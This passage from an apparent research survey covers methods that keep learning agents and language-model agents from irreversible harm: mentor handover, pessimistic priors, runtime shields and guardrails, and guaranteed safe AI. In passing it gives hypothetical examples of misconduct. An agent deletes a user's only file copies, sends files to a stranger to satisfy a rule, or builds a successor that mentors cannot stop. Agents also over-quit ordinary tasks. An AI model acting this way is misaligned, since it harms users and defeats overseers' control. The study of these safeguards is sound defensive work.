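An agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply advice about one situation to others. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that the mentor's advice remains nearly as safe in similar states. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′, they require

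| μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

for some constant L. They call this local generalization. Plaut and colleagues illustrate it with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If L were 0.02 per millimetre, treating the smaller spot as the mentor had treated the larger one would add at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk.

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it finds the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action. If the distance to that state is more than d, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong predictions, and the similarity check ensures that each one adds at most L × d to the risk. The agent also occasionally asks for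 help at random so that the learning algorithm gets enough feedback.

This agent must meet a stricter standard than most learners, because even a low average risk adds up over many steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require its total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

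#### When occasional help is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that no agent can meet both requirements if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose a state is a number between 0 and 1, and the environment's designer divides this range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, but the agent can't use advice about one section to infer which action is safe in another. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections.

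With L = 1, a wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But an agent that guesses wrong half the time over a million steps has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while its mentor is always safe.

The positive results therefore assume that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the absence of danger. Let n be the number of variables that describe a state. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the bounds on both the additional risk and the share of steps with a request for help are proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)):

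| Variables | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

These percentages show how slowly the guarantee improves when a state has many variables. They are not predictions for a real system, because the constants could be large.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent never observes μ, so the guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues use this to prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even when some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward, but it needs an adviser who sometimes takes the best action.

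#### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The mathematical agent measures the distance between states perfectly, which Plaut acknowledges is unrealistic. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* also describes tests in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall.

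The agent could then ask for help, after which a mentor played the rest of the level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. With one of the two best methods, the agent asked when it was not confident in any action. With the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step, so it was likely to get help if it took a long time to finish. This second method worked because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. In a task where reaching the wrong goal is fatal, help could come too late.

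A human mentor may also take time to respond. Plaut suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives.

#### When no mentor is available

Plaut also describes a method he developed with Liaw for agents that have nobody to ask. At each step, the agent can follow its trained policy or abstain by switching to a fallback policy that earns no reward. The trained policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent can therefore try the policy in slightly unfamiliar situations with limited loss of reward, and it abstains in very unfamiliar ones.

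The agent's average regret approaches zero if the situations it meets are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Instead of a mentor, the method uses other prior knowledge, which consists of a safe fallback and the assumption that rewards never drop suddenly. A cliff edge would violate that assumption if the agent measured similarity only by position.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent uses pessimism to decide when to hand over control. Its true rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, an unfamiliar action can improve its reward only slightly and, as far as it can tell, might yield −L.

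The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected value. If even that value is −1 or lower, a trusted mentor chooses the next action instead. Suppose the agent believes there is a probability p that it will receive −L forever from now on. Its expected value is then at most

1 − (L + 1)p

With L = 999, this falls to −1 when p reaches 0.2%, so a small suspicion of disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

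The suspicion comes from the agent's prior, which includes every environment that a computer program can simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. If the robot has never crossed the Bay, one of the environments in the prior behaves exactly like the real one until the robot crosses, and then gives a reward of −L forever. No observation before the first crossing can be evidence against this environment. It also has substantial weight, because a short program can detect a first crossing.

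Ebtekar and Cohen turn this reasoning into a safety guarantee. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event E from the agent's history. There is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent never takes an action that triggers E unless a mentor has triggered it before. If the mentors never cross the Bay, neither does the agent. The designer does not have to list the forbidden events, because the guarantee covers every event with a sufficiently short description.

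Each additional bit in the description doubles the L that the guarantee requires. A larger L also makes the agent slower to accept harmless novelties. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the mentors have to trigger that event at least 36 times before the agent can choose to trigger it.

#### Learning from the mentors

An agent that called on mentors only when it expected disaster might never discover their best strategies. So at each step t, the agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The mentor then keeps control for a number of steps that grows slowly over time.

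Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. Over T steps, the number of exceptions grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). The expected number of handovers prompted by a predicted disaster stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs.

These results describe an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments and say tests will be needed to find out whether L can be set to give both safety and useful performance. The agent also cannot tell good novelties from bad ones, so it may never achieve a simple but unprecedented result that its mentors could not. If it built a successor without the same restrictions, a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

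### Labelling hypothetical behaviour

People can often recognise a disaster from a description or a picture. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a DeepMind method that uses this ability to teach an agent about unsafe states before it visits them.

The method first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, using random behaviour or safe demonstrations. It then uses this model to generate hypothetical behaviour of four kinds:

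- behaviour whose reward the system is most uncertain about
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal that the system is rewarding the wrong thing
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which is likely to include unsafe states
- behaviour that is as different as possible from earlier examples

A person assigns a reward to each step of this behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict these rewards. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent starts work. It plans ahead with the same model and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward.

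The 2019 experiments used simulated users instead of people. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal in a two-dimensional space without entering a forbidden region. During training it started in the lower left corner, close to the goal, and in the test it started in the upper right corner, close to the forbidden region. Methods that learned only from the agent's own behaviour never discovered the region, because the agent reached the goal first. Agents trained with these methods crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test runs. With enough labels, ReQueST reduced crashes to zero, although its agent reached the goal in only about 60% to 80% of runs.

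In a racing game that the agent saw as images, ReQueST also kept the car on the road better than the earlier methods. Leike and Reddy acknowledged that both tasks had simple dynamics, and proposed tests in realistic three-dimensional environments with other agents.

The latent safety filters of Nakamura and colleagues also learn from labelled failures, but their real robot had to spill sweets to provide the examples. ReQueST avoids such failures only if its model can predict a danger that the training data may not contain. In Kosoy's two environments, a person could easily label s₂ as bad, but a model trained only on safe behaviour could not predict which action leads there. Engineers could fill this gap by collecting random behaviour on a real machine, but that risks the failures the method is meant to avoid.

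### What each method assumes about its helper

| Method | What the helper does | What the helper must get right | What else the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Acts in the agent's place | Never sacrifices long-run value, and sometimes takes the best action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
| Asking for help | Shows what to do in the current state | Acts safely, since the agent's safety is measured against the mentor's | A reliable measure of similarity and a mentor policy that is simple enough to learn |
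| Golden Handcuffs | Takes control for one or more steps | Never triggers the harmful event | A large enough L and an event with a short description |
| Labelling hypothetical behaviour | Rates simulated steps | Recognises harm when it appears | A model that can predict the dangerous states |

Delegation, asking for help and Golden Handcuffs need someone who can act safely, even if that person cannot explain why other actions are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage over having a person veto the agent's actions. A mentor may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, then fail to recognise the danger when the agent proposes it. Labelling needs someone who can recognise unsafe states, even if that person could not avoid them, just as a passenger can tell that a plane has crashed without knowing how to fly it.

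The methods also differ in when they need the helper. People can label hypothetical behaviour before the agent starts work and take as long as they like. A mentor who chooses the agent's next action must be available when the agent asks.

A mentor may also have to take over in a situation they would never have got into themselves. For example, a driver who always keeps to a safe speed may have no experience of controlling a car that is already speeding. Kosoy's conditions require the adviser to act well in every state, including states that only the agent's choices would lead to. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their mentors, who have to deal with the results of other policies' actions.

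## Agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a file system, a web browser or a payment service. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. Other software carries out the call and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next call.

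An agent built on a language model lacks most of what planners normally start from. Nobody can list its states, because they include every file, account and running program it could affect, and the agent sees only the text that its tools return. Its possible actions are just as hard to list because it acts by writing text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of 20 tokens. There is also no reliable transition model. The effects of running a script depend on what the script does, and may depend on other programs and on people.

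Whether a call is harmful often depends on its meaning. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer is harmless if the money goes to the user's son, but not if it goes to a new employee also called Bob.

### An agent that frees disk space

A language-model agent could repeat the mistake of Weld and Etzioni's program, which deleted files that had no backup. Suppose a user asks an agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent can list files, copy them to a backup server, delete them and run scripts. Designers can turn some forbidden conditions into checks on its tool calls, but not others:

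| Forbidden condition | What the check needs to know | Can designers write it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the delete tool outside the temporary folder | The path in the call | Yes |
| The agent deletes a file that it has not backed up | Earlier calls and their results | Yes |
| The agent removes the last copy of a file | Every copy, including those that other people make or delete | Only if some software keeps track of all copies |
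| A script deletes files | What the script will do | Partly, by searching for known commands |
| The agent deletes something that somebody will need | People's future plans | No |

In temporal logic, the second condition becomes a rule for each file f:

¬delete(f) W backed-up(f)

Here ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". The agent must not delete the file until it has backed it up, and if it never makes a backup, it must never delete the file. The rule still allows the agent to delete a file that someone has edited since the backup, which loses the edits. The designer can require a new backup after every edit, but the software must then detect edits that other people make.

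Withdrawing an agent's permission to change files outside one folder is more reliable than checking its scripts for "rm", the usual command for deleting files, because the operating system then enforces the limit whatever the script contains. A check for "rm" would miss a script that empties a file by overwriting it.

No check can tell from a tool call whether the last condition holds. *SafePred* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up old logs, which makes it impossible to trace events in a later audit. Designers can only substitute a stricter rule, such as never deleting logs or asking the user before each deletion. Such rules also block or delay harmless deletions.

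Some tool calls make later harm unavoidable. Suppose the agent schedules a job that will erase a folder in four hours, has no permission to cancel it, and needs six hours to back up the folder. No file is missing yet, but some will be lost whatever the agent does next. A shield can block the scheduling call only if its model includes both times and the fact that the agent cannot cancel the job.

### Rules checked before each tool call

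Most defences supplied with tool-using agents consist of rules, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec is a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. For the disk example, a rule could trigger when the agent is about to run code, check whether the code contains a destructive command and, if it does, require the user's approval. A rule can also respond by stopping the agent, carrying out a fixed action or making the model re-examine its plan.

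Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a code-writing agent with 25 types of risky instruction, 30 of each. They report that it stopped over 90% of unsafe programs. Their results by category add up to 333 flagged programs out of 364, excluding two types of bug that the agent's programs did not contain. They judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless on inspection. The instructions closest to the disk example were to delete sensitive files, but the agent ran no code in any of those 30 cases, so the rules had nothing to check.

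In a second test, a simulated household robot received instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the category. Adding rules reduced this to zero and lowered the share of safe tasks it completed only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks, so these results apply to hazards the designer foresaw. When a language model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

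*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) takes its rules from laws and company handbooks. A language model extracts the rules and translates them into temporal logic. Another agent checks each proposed action against the rules for that type of action. Because some extracted rules are inaccurate or unimportant, each has a learned weight. ShieldAgent calculates one score for taking the action and another for not taking it, and allows the action if the first exceeds the second by a set margin.

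ShieldAgent correctly classified about 91% of a web agent's runs as safe or unsafe on its developers' own benchmark, compared with 83% for an earlier system called GuardAgent. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe runs. In a harder test, it supervised the web agent during its tasks. On GitLab, a platform for software projects, the share of completed tasks that complied with the rules rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a rule.

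AgentSpec and ShieldAgent can take earlier steps into account, but they represent only forbidden actions and don't calculate which states make harm unavoidable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that AgentSpec and similar monitors give guarantees for only one step or a few steps ahead. Rules that judge each call separately can also miss harm that builds up over several ordinary calls. For example, the disk agent could back up a file, delete the original, and later delete the only remaining copy when it clears old backups to save space.

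### Rules about the order of actions

Researchers first applied temporal logic to robots that take directions from a language model. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) translates constraints in plain English into formulas and combines them into one automaton, which monitors the robot's progress and rules out steps that break a constraint. In one demonstration, the robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints, including not visiting the bedside table before the bookshelf and visiting the television after shelving the book. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) also uses temporal logic, with formulas about the actions available in the robot's current surroundings.

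An automaton built only from the constraints does not describe the house. If the television is behind a locked door, shelving the book makes a violation unavoidable. Software would need a model of the rooms and doors to detect this in advance.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a map of unsafe states. Its shield enforces written manuals, such as a company's rules for booking travel. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, and software turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses a tool call and the environment determines the result. Each position in the game records the requirements the agent still has to meet. The software marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable.

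Suppose a manual requires the disk agent to notify the owner of every deleted file before finishing, and allows it to look up an owner only while the file exists. If the agent deletes a file before looking up its owner, it breaks neither rule at that moment but can no longer finish correctly. The game would mark the early deletion as unsafe. A rule that only forbade finishing without a notification would stop the agent after the file was already gone, when it could no longer look up the owner.

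The shield also checks the arguments of each call, such as the class of a flight. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent which rule the call would break and suggests a call that makes progress. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. The table shows the success rates for some of their tests, with the shield giving its feedback as text:

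| Tasks | Language model | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Bank | Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% |
| Healthcare | Qwen3 | 23% | 92% |

Each set had 39 to 57 tasks, so the small gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 could be due to chance. Earlier rule-based systems helped less, often because the agent kept repeating a blocked call.

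The calculation on the game is exact, but its inputs come from language models. One model writes the formulas, and another interprets the task description and some of the tool results. If the first omits a rule or the second misreads a result, the shield can allow a forbidden call. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop the agent from telling a customer something false.

### Predicting harm several steps ahead

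Other guardrails treat a task as a series of states and estimate which ones the agent is likely to reach. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household robot that turns on a stove and then leaves the kitchen for another errand. An expert chooses a few yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The software records many runs and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. It uses these counts to estimate the probability that the agent will remain safe. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the software adds a warning to the model's instructions.

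This probability depends on what the agent usually does, whereas the unsafe region depends on the best that any policy could do. If a robot in the Bay always crossed, ProbGuard would estimate a 10% risk there, although the Bay is safe because the robot could go back. The estimate therefore doesn't show that harm is unavoidable, but it is still a good reason to warn an agent that might change course.

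In tests with household tasks, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without them. The strictest version stopped the agent instead of warning it. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. In simulated driving, with a system that did not use a language model, ProbGuard warned before every violation, up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. Some warnings came only a hundredth of a second before the violation unless the researchers chose a stricter threshold. They learned each driving model from 30 runs, which is too few for a statistical guarantee.

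#### Guardrails that learn the unsafe region

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the value function from reachability analysis to text. Its guardrail, ReGuard, estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The failure set contains outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, instead of forbidden words. ReGuard therefore approximately represents the states from which failure is unavoidable. It also learns a recovery policy that takes over when the agent proposes a dangerous action.

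One of their test tasks shows the difference between a failure and an unsafe state. A shopping agent must bring a cart to at most $50 before checkout, and it can remove only a few items. With k removals left, the cart is safe if

total − (sum of the k most expensive items) ≤ 50

Suppose a cart costs $120, its two most expensive items cost $40 and $35, and the agent has two removals left. The agent can bring the total down to $45, so the cart is safe. If it first removes a $5 item, its last removal can bring the total down only to $75. Going over budget is then unavoidable, even before checkout.

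In the experiment, the agent could remove up to five items. ReGuard kept within the budget from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five of eight for the small language model it was built from. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also managed seven without special training.

In the larger driving tests, a language model received a written description of the car's surroundings and chose how to steer around obstacles. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 40% for GPT-5 prompted to act as the guardrail with minimal reasoning and 85% for a guardrail given the car's exact position. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail.

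Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. Adding a recovery policy to this monitor barely increased the number of safe arrivals, because the monitor often detected the danger too late for recovery.

In another test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, played by a second language model. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 45% to 64%. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the share rose from 26% to 42%. The researchers had told ReGuard which way the driver should steer, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver.

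ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably detects failures, and it learns one failure set at a time. Driving simulators exist, but no simulator covers everything a company's employees might need from their files.

Other researchers apply reachability within the language model. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) looks for partial texts that inevitably lead to a harmful response. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses barrier functions to correct each token, but its guarantee holds only locally.

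#### Language models as world models

SafePred uses a language model, instead of building a simulator, to predict the consequences of each proposed action, including delayed ones such as the untraceable audit. It then rejects actions that lead to high-risk states or has the agent replan. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a smaller network that updates an estimate of risk as the agent works. Both systems can represent future danger, but they do not prove that a state is safe.

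Whether prediction helps depends on how accurate it is and how the agent uses it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found in experiments that giving a world model's predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. For example, if a guardrail wrongly predicts that a backup will succeed, the disk agent could have a reason to delete the original.

### Quitting a risky task

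An agent that cannot tell which actions are safe can stop, which, unlike asking a mentor for help, does not require anyone to take over immediately. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this option in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), using 12 language models and 144 simulated scenarios involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out important details. In one scenario, the agent was asked to send a user's entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses.

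The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit whenever it wanted. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm from any of its possible next actions, or if it needed more information to act safely. It also prohibited quitting if another action was definitely safe, or if the agent could safely find out more. This rule resembles a shield's test for whether any allowed action remains, except that the language model has to judge the actions itself.

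Another language model simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Merely permitting the agent to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The results differed widely between models:

| Model | Safety, before and after the detailed instructions | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
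|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 on average, and the six open ones gained about 0.15. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, so the instructions did not make it safer.

The loss of helpfulness was small partly because of the choice of scenarios. Bonagiri and colleagues used a simulator that made failures more likely, and the models averaged only about 1.0 for helpfulness even without the option to quit, so they had little helpfulness to lose by stopping. An agent that quits 72% of ordinary office tasks would be much less useful. The safety scale also favours quitting, because a run without any risky tool call receives the full 3 points.

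Quitting works as a fallback policy only if stopping is safe. The disk agent can safely quit before it deletes anything, but if it quits after scheduling the job that erases the folder, the job still runs. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that future agents should choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Prompts and learned predictions can make an agent safer without proving that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components:

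- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states a property that the system should have
- a verifier, which provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model

A shield for a small finite model is a simple example. The planner's model is the world model, "never enter the failure set" is the specification, and backward propagation serves as the verifier.

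The best argument for the approach is that a proof covers every situation in the model, including those that nobody thought to test. It may not require understanding the neural network. If software checks each action before it takes effect, the proof can hold however the network chooses its actions, as it does for a shield. A proof matters most when harm is irreversible, because engineers cannot wait for the first failure and then correct the system.

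#### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics can object that nobody can build an adequate world model for an agent that acts among people. A proof does not cover effects that the model leaves out. For the disk agent, the model would have to include what every script does and who will need each file. Small errors also add up over long tasks. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) adds that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe, because errors in its observations, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

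Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and that it should overestimate them where possible. A model for the disk agent could assume that any script may delete any file it has permission to delete, so engineers would not need to predict what a particular script does. Overestimating is cautious because extra outcomes never shrink the unsafe region.

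The drawback is that an agent with broad permissions could hardly run any script. The answer is therefore most convincing when engineers can restrict the agent, for example by giving it read-only access to most files. It does not help with types of effects that the modellers never considered.

#### Can anyone specify harm?

The specification raises a similar problem. The rule "Every file must keep at least one readable copy" protects the user's data from deletion, but an agent could satisfy it by sending all the files to a stranger. The designer can also forbid sending files to strangers, but no list of rules is certain to cover every harm.

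*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, in place of a single complete definition, so designers who are unsure what to forbid can consider several versions. A guarantee against one serious harm can also be valuable by itself. A company may want proof that its agent cannot erase the last backup, even if the agent could still send a rude email. Such a guarantee works well for a system with one narrow job but is much less reassuring for a general assistant, whose varied tasks can cause many different harms.

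#### The state of the work in late 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes safety guarantees among its research priorities, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". It describes the option of turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that software can verify. This suits only some skills. For example, a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket but cannot write down how they recognise their mother. Another option is to build large systems from small verified parts, starting with the hardware.

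*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that software can verify. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error of such simplifications or improved a policy with a safety guarantee. These results make the idea more plausible, but the paper presents the combined system as a goal for future research.

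MENTOR already has a small version of all three components for agents that act through language. Its game is a world model of tool calls and their results, its formulas are the specification, and its software checks each call against both. It has no bound on how often the language models mistranslate a manual or misread a result. Anand and colleagues compare each translation with test cases that another language model writes, but acknowledge that agreement does not prove the translation correct.
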